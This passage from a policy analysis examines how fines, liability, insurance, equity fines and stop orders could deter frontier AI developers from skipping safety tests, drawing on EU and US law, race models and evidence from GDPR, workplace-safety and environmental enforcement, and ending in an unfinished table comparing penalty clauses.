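EU law requires penalties to be proportionate. The Charter of Fundamental Rights sets this requirement for criminal penalties, and the AI Act repeats it for its own fines. Judges apply it to individual fines, as the court in Bonn did with 1&1's, and to the laws behind them.

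A firm can object that the break-even fine makes it pay for other people's violations, because the fine includes a multiplier for those that go undetected. An economist would answer that the firm took a gamble with the odds in its favour, since it might not be caught, and that the fine only makes those odds fair. This answer has some support in the EU, where privacy regulators may use a deterrence multiplier. But a judge who thinks in terms of blame will find it easier to approve a fine of twice the gain than one of ten times the gain.

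In the United States, the Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, which courts take to mean fines grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court to Decide Standard for Analyzing Excessive Fines Clause Challenge* (2026) describes a pending case about how to measure gravity. Kenneth Jouppi, a pilot, loaded the equivalent of three cases of a customer's beer onto a flight to an Alaskan community that bans alcohol. One six-pack was visible. The state took the plane, worth about $95,000, and Alaska's highest court upheld the forfeiture because of the harm alcohol does in rural Alaska generally. Jouppi argues that courts should weigh what the particular defendant did. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in July 2026 to hear the case and will probably rule by July 2027.

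The test a court uses could greatly affect AI fines. A skipped test that led to no accident looks minor if the court considers only the harm the developer caused, but almost any fine would pass if the court can consider a catastrophe that such an offence could lead to. Jouppi's case is criminal, and Jones Day notes that courts are still working out whether the Excessive Fines Clause covers penalties for civil infractions, which most AI fines are.

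The Supreme Court has not settled whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies. Colorado's highest court decided that it does, reasoning that the clause restrains government power and is not a purely personal right like the privilege against self-incrimination, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Excessive Fines Clause Applies to Corporations*. In August 2025 a New York appeals court held that the $464 million order in Donald Trump's civil fraud case was an excessive fine, according to the Cato Institute. The order was for disgorgement, which is meant to take back gains, so the clause can limit even a sum that a government describes as the offender's profit.

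Daily fines may be easier to defend. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld nearly $30,000 in fines against Jim Ficken, a Florida homeowner who let his grass grow too long. *The Excessive Fines Clause*, a page by the Institute for Justice, which fights such fines in court, criticizes the judges for accepting the total simply because the $500 daily fine was lawful. On that reasoning, a court that accepted $1 million for one day of an AI violation would also accept $365 million for a year.

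Procedural rules can also limit fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud in in-house proceedings, because the Constitution guarantees the accused a jury trial. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then had to defend fines on mobile phone companies that had let others obtain customers' location data, including about $57 million for AT&T and $80 million for T-Mobile. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the companies lost by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026. The FCC's orders are not binding, so a company can refuse to pay, and the government collects only if the Justice Department sues and proves its case afresh to a jury.

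Congress can let a regulator investigate AI developers and propose fines, but a firm that refuses to pay loses little by waiting. The Justice Department has five years to sue over an FCC order, may decide not to, and cannot charge interest on the unpaid amount. If a firm earns 8% a year on its money, a $200 million fine paid five years late costs it only $136 million in today's terms. The FRONTIER Act would skip the agency order for its main fines by having the Attorney General or state attorneys general enforce them directly. If a statute does use agency orders, Congress would need to fund enough lawyers to take refusals to court.

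### When the prize is worth more than the fine

The break-even formula assumes that some feasible fine can exceed the gain. The first developer to build a model much more capable than any rival's might win a whole market, or more, and economists have begun to model how a prize that large affects developers' caution.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the finance researcher Tan finds that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race if the catastrophe would hurt every competitor, including those that held back. A simplified version with two developers shows why. The first to deploy a powerful system wins $100 billion, but there is a 20% chance that the system causes a catastrophe that costs each developer $500 billion.

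| If the rival is about to deploy | Prize | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 80% of $100 billion | 20% of −$500 billion | −$20 billion |
| Wait, so the rival deploys | None | 20% of −$500 billion | −$100 billion |

Deploying has an expected loss, but that loss is $80 billion smaller than the loss from waiting. If the catastrophe cost each developer ten times as much, both losses would be far larger and the difference would still be $80 billion. Only a cost that falls on the developer that deploys, and not on the one that waits, changes that difference. Even if the authorities were certain to catch an unsafe deployment, the fine would have to exceed $80 billion to deter it. The AI Act's 3% ceiling for a company with $68 billion in turnover is about $2 billion.

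Sharing the prize also narrows the gap. If the law gave the runner-up 30% of the winnings, deploying first would be only $32 billion better than waiting. In Tan's full model, private liability stops reckless deployment when it reaches the combined loss to both competitors, or twice what one suffers. In this example that is $1 trillion, more than nearly any developer could pay, so the remedy runs into the judgment-proof problem. Tan replies that developers cannot tell in advance whether an accident would leave anyone to enforce the judgment, so the threat still deters. That seems right for accidents that a court could survive, but the amount the firm can pay is still limited.

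All of this assumes that the rival will deploy. Tan contrasts the result with an earlier model in which competitors choose before the race begins and a high enough risk of disaster makes mutual restraint stable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without any government involvement, and finds that pacing is easier to sustain if the firms bear any of the losses they would impose on society. Fines and liability can therefore help even when they are too small on their own to deter a firm determined to race.

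Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the speed of frontier AI development comes from competition for a prize. In the model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. Averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two causes of that gap, the contest explains 65% of it, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe is 25%. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not measurements. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research and sets the strength of the contest to match, so the assumptions partly determine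 the result.

Gan's distinction between safety effort and speed is still useful to a drafter. In the model, making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the common limit on research lowers it to 4%. A fine for skipped tests enforces safety effort but does not reduce the reward for speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, does the same through audits and sets no penalties.

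*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models sanctions in a race between AI developers. In each round, developers choose whether to follow safety precautions, which take money and time. Unsafe developers move s times as fast, but with probability r they suffer a disaster and lose everything they have gained. When the prize is large and the race short, unsafe development is better even for society if r is below 1 − 1/s, and safe development wins without intervention if r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, those limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, everybody would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe developers win and others copy them.

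In this model, safe developers sanction an unsafe one by slowing it down, for example by refusing to work with it, and lose some speed themselves. If the sanction is strong enough to stop both sides, and the prize is large, safe behaviour prevails wherever it is better for society. But sanctions can also suppress risk-taking that would have done more good than harm. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which summarises this line of work, reports that sanctioning only developers that had voluntarily committed to safety avoided this over-regulation. Because a disaster in the model harms only the careless developer, the model suits product failures better than catastrophes. It also offers little guidance on cash fines, because a rich developer can pay one without slowing down.

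### Paying in shares

Coffee's answer to the deterrence trap was the equity fine, by which a convicted company issues new shares and gives them to a fund for victims of crime. If a company has N shares and the court wants to take a fraction f of its value, it orders

new shares = N × f/(1 − f)

If a company with nine million shares is fined 10%, it issues one million new shares to a fund. The fund then owns a tenth of the company and can sell its stake. Existing shareholders' ownership shrinks by a tenth, but the company keeps its cash, so it has less reason to lay people off.

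An equity fine can also be larger than a cash fine, because a share price includes the profits investors expect the company to earn in the future. Coffee singled out young, fast-growing companies with little cash, which fairly describes many AI laboratories. On Anthropic's first day of trading, 1% of its shares reached a value of about $17.5 billion, more than the company's sales in the preceding quarter.

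Coffee also hoped managers would fear that the fund might sell its stake to a hostile bidder, but that fear would be weak at a founder-controlled company such as Anthropic. A bigger weakness is that the government would have created a fund that profits when the developer does. Coffee wanted an independent trustee whose only duty was to get the best price, but such a trustee would have reason to oppose a later suspension of the developer's model. He conceded that the idea lacked clear precedent but argued that a state able to revoke a company's charter can surely take some of its shares. The company's total value still caps the fine, so a fine on the firm worth $20 billion would fall far short of $100 billion.

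### Holding executives liable

The person who breaks a rule may face different risks from the company. Coffee describes a middle manager who has a 50% chance of being fired for missing a profit target, while breaking the law to meet it carries a 40% risk of the company getting caught. The crime makes sense for the manager even though it is a bad risk for the company. Coffee concluded that prosecutors should pursue both the manager and the company. He thought most corporate crime began with lower and middle managers. But the decision to release a frontier model usually reaches the top of the company, so personal liability may suit AI developers better than the conglomerates he had in mind.

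A company can easily offset fines on individuals. If an executive faces a 10% chance of a $10 million fine for skipping the test, the company can offer $1 million in extra pay and still keep $19 million of its saving. A law can forbid reimbursement, but bonuses are hard to police. Prison is harder to compensate for, and it also deters people whose company has no money left. Shavell counts criminal liability among the remedies for judgment-proof firms, though it is expensive for society.

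The main weakness of prosecuting individuals is that guilt is hard to prove. Prosecutors usually have to show that a person broke the law knowingly, but a release decision may pass through dozens of people who each saw only part of the evidence. Making one named officer legally responsible for safety solves this problem but may discourage good candidates from taking the job.

### Insurance and early damages

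Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay for the risk in advance. If the $20 billion firm has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, a fair premium for full cover is $1 billion a year, so the firm bears the full expected harm. The safety programme that halves the risk for $150 million would save the firm $500 million in premiums, so the firm would buy it.

Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Otherwise the premium stays at $1 billion whatever the firm does, and Shavell shows that a fully insured firm then takes no care. Without insurance, it would at least be careful to protect its own $20 billion. Insurers can check whether a factory has sprinklers, but to judge an AI developer's care they would need model evaluations and access to its security. They also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to price one. An insurer's own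 assets are limited too, and one that could never pay $100 billion has no reason to charge for that much.

A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both asset minimums and compulsory insurance may keep out firms that ought to be in the business. His 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 a year but possible losses of several million. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily pay for the risk they create. A $100 billion minimum would leave frontier AI to a few of the world's largest companies.

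The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a developer causes a small accident that could have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages, on top of compensation, for the risk of the larger one. Victims could not collect $80 billion of the $100 billion harm from the $20 billion firm, and at a 1% chance of that harm, the expected uncollected harm is $800 million. If the same carelessness has a 20% chance of causing a small accident first, the punitive damages should be $800 million divided by 0.2, or $4 billion. The firm can pay that, and its total expected loss rises to the full $1 billion.

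The calculation needs two probabilities that nobody knows. It also fails if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first, and it gives developers a strong reason to hide small accidents. American courts might not allow the award either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than about nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. A $4 billion award for an accident that did $10 million of harm would be 400 times the damages.

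### Orders to stop

A developer ordered to take a model off the market loses sales and its lead over rivals, so the penalty grows with the model's value. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that under Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can require a provider to reduce a model's risks and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also accept a provider's promises, make them binding and close the matter.

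Suppose a provider has €20 billion in turnover and earns a quarter of it from selling one model in the EU. Withdrawing the model for six months would cost the provider €2.5 billion in sales, compared with a maximum fine of €600 million. But the provider could still sell the model elsewhere and use it for its own research. Withdrawal would also hurt EU businesses that depend on the model, which makes the Commission less likely to use the power and the threat less believable. Preparing a withdrawal case also takes experts. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030, over four times the size of the unit that began the work.

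The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would reach further, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its sale. The developer would then lose time in a race that rewards speed. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate. It could also demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer had met its conditions or the risk had passed.

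The fine of up to $10 million a day would not be enough to make a large developer obey a shutdown order. A company with Anthropic's daily sales and adjusted margin would lose about $28 million a day by shutting down, so paying the fine would cost it less. The order gets its force from the threat of prison for wilful violators.

The Secretary can issue an order only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would bar every other federal official from restricting a model for that reason. A developer that skipped a test on a model nobody has shown to be dangerous would face only the ordinary fines. An order also stops one developer while its rivals continue, including foreign ones the Secretary cannot restrict. It is a severe penalty for that developer, but it does not slow the race between developers as a limit on all of them would.

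## Are large fines paid, and do they change what firms do?

A fine deters only if firms expect to pay it. The best evidence on this comes from the GDPR, because its biggest targets include companies that now develop AI.

### What Ireland has collected

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is their main privacy regulator for the whole EU. By April 2026 it had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. The totals below come from adding up its published list by year of decision.

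| Year of decision | Fines imposed | Collected by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €0.8 million | €0.8 million |
| 2021 | €225 million | €0.3 million |
| 2022 | €1,078 million | €17.6 million |
| 2023 | €1,552 million | €1.3 million |
| 2024 | €652 million | €0.04 million |
| 2025 | €531 million | €0.1 million |

Nearly all the rest is tied up in appeals. Under Irish law nobody has to pay a privacy fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. Every fine above €17 million is on appeal, including one that WhatsApp received in August 2021. The regulator has collected 21 fines, 19 of them from bodies such as councils, universities, banks and a courier firm. The other two were €17 million from Meta and €450,000 from Twitter. An appeal can cost millions in legal fees, so it makes sense to appeal a €225 million fine but not a €50,000 one.

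News reports have made the payment record look slightly worse than it is. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that companies had paid less than 10% of the 2020 fines, but the regulator lists all six as collected. The reports seem to have compared the fines imposed each year with the money received that year.

Google's latest fine shows how long the process can take. After consumer groups complained about how Google handled location data, the regulator opened an inquiry in February 2020 into conduct since May 2018. It announced a €403 million fine on 21 September 2026 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Google challenged the fine in court in November (*Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, The Irish Times, 2026). If Google loses and pays in September 2031, and its money earns 8% a year, about €165 million set aside in early 2020 would cover the fine.

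Let s be the chance that a fine survives an appeal, r the yearly return the firm earns on its money, and n the number of years before it pays. Then

effective fine = F × s/(1 + r)^n

If a firm has a 70% chance of surviving, earns an 8% annual return and would pay the fine after five years, a $200 million fine deters it about as much as an immediate fine of $95 million. The break-even fine for the skipped test would then rise from $200 million to a nominal $420 million.

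Delay of this kind depends on procedure. An appeal does not suspend a European Commission antitrust fine, so the company must pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. In July 2026 Google lost its challenge to a €4.1 billion antitrust fine from 2018 (Foo and Kar-Gupta, 2026, *Google loses fight against record €4.1 billion EU antitrust fine*). The case took eight years, but payment was secured throughout. The Commission will also impose the AI Act's fines on providers of general-purpose models, and the same EU rule on appeals should apply. The Act leaves most other fines to national authorities, so a country with rules like Ireland's could see the same backlog.

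### How close fines come to the ceiling

Dividing some of the largest European fines by the company's worldwide revenue in the year before the decision gives these rough shares.

| Fine | Amount | Share of turnover | Ceiling | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, antitrust, 2018 | €4.1 billion after a court reduced it | 4% | 10% | Upheld |
| Meta, privacy, 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 4% | On appeal |
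| Uber, privacy, 2026 | €825 million | 1.8% | 4% | Uber said it would appeal |
| Amazon, privacy, 2021 | €746 million | 0.2% | 4% | Annulled |
| Google, privacy, 2026 | €403 million | 0.1% | 4% | Challenged in court |

Meta's fine was about a quarter of the maximum and Google's privacy fine about 3%. If the AI Act's fines followed the same pattern, a provider with €20 billion in turnover and a €600 million ceiling would pay between €18 million and €170 million. The Meta and Google fines were also exceptionally large, and PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

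In March 2026 a Luxembourg court agreed that Amazon had broken the law but annulled its fine because the regulator had not assessed whether Amazon was negligent. PPC Land cites an estimate that companies have contested or overturned nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. That must be too low, since the Irish appeals alone cover €4 billion. Adding Amazon's fine brings the contested or overturned share to about two-thirds.

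The same gap appears outside Europe. Ontario raised its maximum workplace safety fine for companies from C$100,000 to C$1.5 million per charge. A hospital that had failed to protect its nurses from assault then faced 14 charges and up to C$21 million in fines. *Workplace Violence Against Nurses in Canada* reports that the hospital pleaded guilty to two charges, prosecutors dropped the rest, and it paid C$100,000, the old maximum for a single charge. The assaults on its nurses continued.

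### Fines on AI companies

In November 2024 Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. It said OpenAI had not reported a data breach, had shown no legal basis for training on personal data, and had no system for checking users' ages. This was the only final GDPR decision against a generative AI company in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI objected that the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period. But the fine was well under 1% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2024.

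A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. In February 2024, weeks after the Italian proceedings formally began, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment. The judge held in Tribunale di Roma (2026) that Italy should have handed over the case at that point, and did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal.

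According to PPC Land, two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, argue that other foreign AI companies could copy the sequence by launching without an EU office, waiting for investigations to open, and then establishing themselves in the country whose regulator they prefer. They add that Ireland may have no power over what OpenAI did before February 2024, which would leave no authority able to punish it. The AI Act closes this gap for general-purpose models, because only the Commission can fine their providers. The ruling comes from a single judge, and the Garante can appeal.

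Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had got faster results with an order. On 30 March 2023 it banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. Within two weeks it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made a list of changes, and the service returned to Italy that spring. The order only partly succeeded, because the Garante later complained that OpenAI never ran the information campaign on the list.

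Clearview AI, an American company that sells a face-search tool built from pictures on the internet, has mostly ignored its European fines. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and Britain fined it more than £7.5 million. France added €5.2 million in 2023 after Clearview failed to comply with the first decision, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI*. The Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to about €96 million plus the British fine.

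Clearview has said that it has no clients or premises in France and that EU privacy law does not apply to it, according to Fortune (2024). If a firm has no European assets, a regulator has nothing to seize. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that three years after the Italian fine, the Garante was still seeking the US Federal Trade Commission's help to serve official notice of it. Clearview's servers still held the pictures of Italians that the Garante had ordered the company to delete.

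Clearview did fight the British case. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview warned that the accompanying order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*), which is some evidence that it fears the order more than the fine. Large AI developers would find it harder to ignore a European fine, because they have offices and paying customers in Europe.

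The Dutch regulator fined Uber after finding that between 2020 and 2022 its software had deactivated drivers suspected of fraud without properly informing them. Uber says its process now includes human review and that software alone no longer deactivates accounts permanently, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*. So the practice changed before the fine, and the cause could be the investigation, the drivers' complaints, bad publicity or all of them. The cause is similarly hard to identify in most single cases, so researchers prefer to study many firms at once.

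### When the fine goes up

In 2016, a catch-up increase raised the maximum American workplace safety fines by 78% in one step. Its effect is hard to isolate because the maximums rose on the same day for every employer under federal enforcement, leaving no obvious comparison group. Government statistics put injuries and illnesses in private industry at 3.3 per 100 full-time workers in 2013, 2.9 in 2016, and 2.8 in each of the next three years. The rate was falling before the increase and almost stopped falling after it. Many other things affect injuries, so this does not prove that higher fines failed, but it rules out a large, quick improvement. The effect may have been small because employers rarely paid the maximum. EHS Today, a safety magazine, asked at the time how much the increase could achieve if the agency kept negotiating settlements that reduced or cancelled fines.

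The economist Sarah Stafford studied a larger increase in fines. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency changed how it calculated fines for mishandling hazardous waste, and some rose tenfold or more. Stafford compared violations at thousands of facilities before and after the change, allowing for the fact that inspectors do not choose sites at random. Violations fell, but by much less than the size of the increase might suggest. This change also applied to all facilities at once, so other causes, such as firms learning the rules, could explain some of the fall.

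*Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (2026), a study of Australian drivers, offers a better comparison. Speeding fines rose for several offences, but only drivers caught at 11–12 km/h over the limit also faced more demerit points, which count towards losing a licence. The study found an effect mainly in that group, and no comparable effect where only the fine rose. Drivers in that group who were caught by mobile cameras also became more likely to name somebody else as the driver. Motorists are not companies, and the effect of a few extra dollars may be too small to measure. Still, points work on rich and poor drivers alike, and they build up with each offence, much as the threat of suspending an AI model would.

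A higher fine can also fail to reduce violations if the regulator responds by checking less often. Under two of the monitoring policies modeled in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), the regulator checks half as often when the fine doubles, and violations do not change. Under the policy that is best over the long run, a higher fine does reduce violations. A legislature that raises fines should therefore not cut the inspection budget at the same time.

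### When the regulator turns up

In a 2005 article, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward examined water pollution from a little over 200 American pulp and paper mills and estimated that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds over the following year. Nearly all of the effect came through other mills, which responded almost as strongly as the mill that was fined. Warnings and other non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. Nearby mills probably see a fine as a sign that the regulator is serious, and so think they are more likely to be fined themselves.

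The main weakness of this evidence is that regulators do not issue fines at random, and they may issue them when violations would have fallen anyway. Mills also report their own discharges, so a manager worried about fines could change the report instead of the pollution. Violations were fairly rare to begin with, so the two-thirds drop was fairly small in absolute terms.

Random inspections avoid the first problem. A 2012 article by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared about 400 Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with similar eligible workplaces that they had not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The design is strong, but it measures the effect of the whole inspection, including advice and repairs, so it does not show how much the fines contributed.

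Publicity can extend a fine's effect to other workplaces. From 2009 the workplace safety agency issued press releases about fines above a cutoff, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson compared cases just above and just below the cutoff. After a press release, similar workplaces within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations, and Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. Firms on either side of the cutoff paid nearly the same amount, so the drop came from the publicity. Local newspapers and unions presumably helped spread the news.

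According to Claims Journal (2015), a review that year found strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries, but mixed evidence that the general threat of inspection does. A newer review, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, reports that enforcement is more effective when penalties are high, but not when they are low. It also cites an American study in which inspections and advisory visits were associated with fewer deaths, but higher average penalties were not. The review warns against generalising, because firms that are fined differ from firms that fix problems after receiving a letter.

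Sally Simpson and colleagues carried out the broadest review, which covers corporate crime in general, for the Campbell Collaboration in 2014. They found that laws and punishments alone had small effects at best, while the clearest results came from regulators who combined several measures, such as inspections, education and penalties. But the studies they reviewed vary greatly in quality, few were experiments, and they measure everything from pollution to managers' answers in questionnaires.

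### What investors lose

Share prices provide another test, since in an efficient market a company's value should fall by at least the size of an unexpected fine. In a 2013 article, Gregor Langus, Massimo Motta and Luca Aguzzoni studied companies that the European Commission had investigated for antitrust breaches. They found that share prices fell by about 3% after a surprise inspection and by about 3.6% after a decision against the company. The fine accounted for less than a tenth of the loss, and they attributed most of the rest to the end of the illegal profits.

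Adrian Ford and colleagues found in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* that shares fell by around 1% in the three days after a privacy fine. In almost all cases, shareholders lost far more than the fine. The study covered only a few dozen announcements, so a chance drop in one big company's shares could move the average.

A 1% fall from Anthropic's value after its first day of trading would cost its shareholders more than eight times the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue, at the company's current rate of sales. But a fine may not always cause such a fall. In a 2017 study of British financial penalties, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that the damage to a firm's reputation was nearly nine times the fine when it had wronged its customers or investors, and that there was no such loss when it had wronged other people. A skipped safety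 test mostly endangers outsiders, so investors might not react much to a fine for one.

### Firms that come out ahead

In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012), John Connor and Robert Lande examined whether price-fixing was still profitable in the United States. They added up fines, damages and the estimated cost of prison terms, and compared the total with the overcharge, scaled up to account for cartels that escape detection. Sanctions came to between 9% and 21% of the level needed to deter price-fixing, so they would have to be roughly five to eleven times as large.

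Connor and Lande's result depends on two uncertain inputs, the detection probability and the average overcharge, and other economists have estimated lower overcharges. The sample also includes only cartels that formed despite the law, so it leaves out firms that the same penalties deterred from price-fixing. The result therefore shows that penalties were too low to stop these cartels, and it is compatible with the estimate that anti-cartel policy prevents about two-thirds of the harm.

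Drug companies have paid larger sums. The campaign group Public Citizen counted 482 settlements with American authorities between 1991 and 2021, worth $62.3 billion. Polyak and Zdyrski (2026), in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, compare the penalties of 15 heavily penalised companies with their 2019 revenue. Over three decades, the median company paid roughly 12% of one year's revenue in the group that spent the smallest share of revenue on research, and about 6% in the group that spent the largest.

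Penalties equal to 12% of a year's revenue, spread over 31 years, come to about 0.4% of revenue a year. If illegal marketing raised a company's sales by 1% and it kept 60 cents of each extra dollar, it would gain 0.6% of revenue a year, more than it paid in penalties. But nobody knows the true gain, and revenue was lower in the 1990s than in 2019, so comparing penalties with 2019 revenue understates how heavy the earlier ones were. Polyak and Zdyrski do not test whether fines changed behaviour. They fitted their model's eight constants to eight observations of each index, so its predictions about when compliance collapses deserve little weight.

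### A fine as a price

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe an experiment in which a fine increased the behaviour it was meant to deter. They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, where some parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging 10 shekels, under $3 at the time, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high when the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later. They suggested that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and now felt that they were paying for a service.

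The experiment was small, with six centres in one city, and the fine was less than a babysitter charged for an hour. It did not test a fine larger than the benefit of being late. Lin and Yang's *Fine Enough or Don't Fine at All* (2006) models the same situation and shows how a small fine can destroy a norm while a large one still deters. Another reading is that parents might have feared before the fine that the centre would expel their child, and then learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a 10-shekel bill.

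That reading applies easily to companies. A developer unsure how a government would react to a skipped test may be cautious. Once the law caps its loss at $1 million, it can budget for that amount. The part about guilt applies less well to companies, though some engineers may well regard a safety test as a professional duty, and a low fine could weaken their case against a manager who wants to skip it.

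### Size or certainty

Most of the evidence suggests that a higher chance of paying a fine deters more than a proportionally larger fine, although the two have the same effect in the basic formula. A tenfold rise in hazardous-waste fines had a modest effect, and higher speeding fines had none on their own, while a single additional fine at a paper mill or one press release changed behaviour at many other sites. Managers notice an inspector or a neighbour's penalty, but they may never read a change in a schedule of maximum fines.

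Fines still need to reach a minimum size, since enforcement with low penalties achieved little in the labour reviews and may even have backfired in Haifa. It makes sense to first set the fine above what a firm gains from the violation, and then spend on detection.

### From factories to AI developers

These studies mostly concern thousands of ordinary firms making small, routine savings, and there are several reasons to doubt that frontier AI developers would respond the same way. Amelia Haviland and colleagues found in 2012 that inspections with penalties cut injuries at Pennsylvania factories by 19% to 24% a year over the next two years, but they found no such effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees. The typical penalty may have been too small for a big employer to notice, or big employers may already have had safety staff. The reductions came from workplaces far smaller than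 OpenAI or Google.

AI violations are also harder to detect. An inspector can see that a machine lacks a guard, and a paper mill must measure its discharges every month, but a rushed evaluation of an AI model leaves a report that looks much like a careful one. Small factories usually pay their fines, while large developers can afford to fight, and the Irish record suggests that they would fight any fine big enough to matter.

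Average reductions are a poor measure of success when one failure could be a disaster. Suppose six developers each have an independent 15% chance of a serious violation in a given year. The chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.85^6, or 62%. If enforcement worked as well as it did at the paper mills and cut each developer's chance to 5%, the combined chance would still be 26%. A two-thirds reduction would be a major success for factory injuries, but an AI regulator would need a much larger one.

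With six developers and perhaps one fine every few years, it would also be hard to learn from the fines. Nobody could run the comparisons that Shimshack and Ward made, and each developer could attribute a rival's fine to that rival's particular mistakes.

But violations are easier to detect when there are few firms to watch. American workplace safety inspectors can reach only a small share of workplaces in a year, so their agency has to rely on making examples of some firms to deter the rest. An AI regulator could examine every frontier developer every year, and even keep staff inside the largest, as bank supervisors do. Periodic payments can also keep up pressure on a single large firm. When the European Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 for breaking the EU's rules on digital platforms, it gave Google 60 days to comply or face further periodic payments of up to 5% of worldwide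 turnover (European Commission, 2026). At that rate, a company with $400 billion in annual sales would owe up to about $55 million for each day of delay. Google had already changed some of its terms for app developers by the time of the decision.

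## How would different penalty clauses perform over ten years?

A legislature can test a penalty clause on paper before any regulator uses it. It works out the largest fine the clause allows for a few typical firms and compares that with each firm's break-even fine. Here are four clauses to test:

- Clause A: up to $1 million per violation, fixed in dollars, as in California.
- Clause B: the same $1 million, indexed to consumer prices.
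- Clause C: up to 3% of turnover in the preceding financial year or $15 million, whichever is higher. This is the AI Act's rule for model providers, with dollars for euros.
- Clause D: up to 3% of turnover or 3% of AI spending over the latest twelve months, whichever is higher, and never less than $15 million, which rises with prices.

The three firms are invented. The first is a laboratory that sells nothing, spends $1 billion a year on AI and would gain $20 million from a violation. The second is a developer whose yearly turnover rose from $5 billion to $60 billion in one year and who would gain $200 million. The third is a conglomerate with $400 billion in turnover that would also gain $200 million. The laboratory resembles Safe Superintelligence, which a co-founder of OpenAI started in 2024 and which had no revenue when Fortune (2025) reported that it was raising money at a valuation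 above $30 billion. The developer resembles Anthropic. The research firm Sacra estimates in *Anthropic* that the company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $80 billion in the first ten months of 2026.

With a 10% chance of detection, the break-even fines are $200 million for the laboratory and $2 billion for each of the others. Inflation is 3% a year, and the regulator decides the case on the last day of the financial year.

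| Clause | Laboratory (needs $200 million) | Fast grower (needs $2 billion) | Conglomerate (needs $2 billion) | Real value of the clause's fixed sum after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million, short by $199 million | $1 million, short by $1.999 billion | $1 million, short by $1.999 billion | $744,000 |
| B | $1 million, short by $199 million | $1 million, short by $1.999 billion | $1 million, short by $1.999 billion | $1 million |
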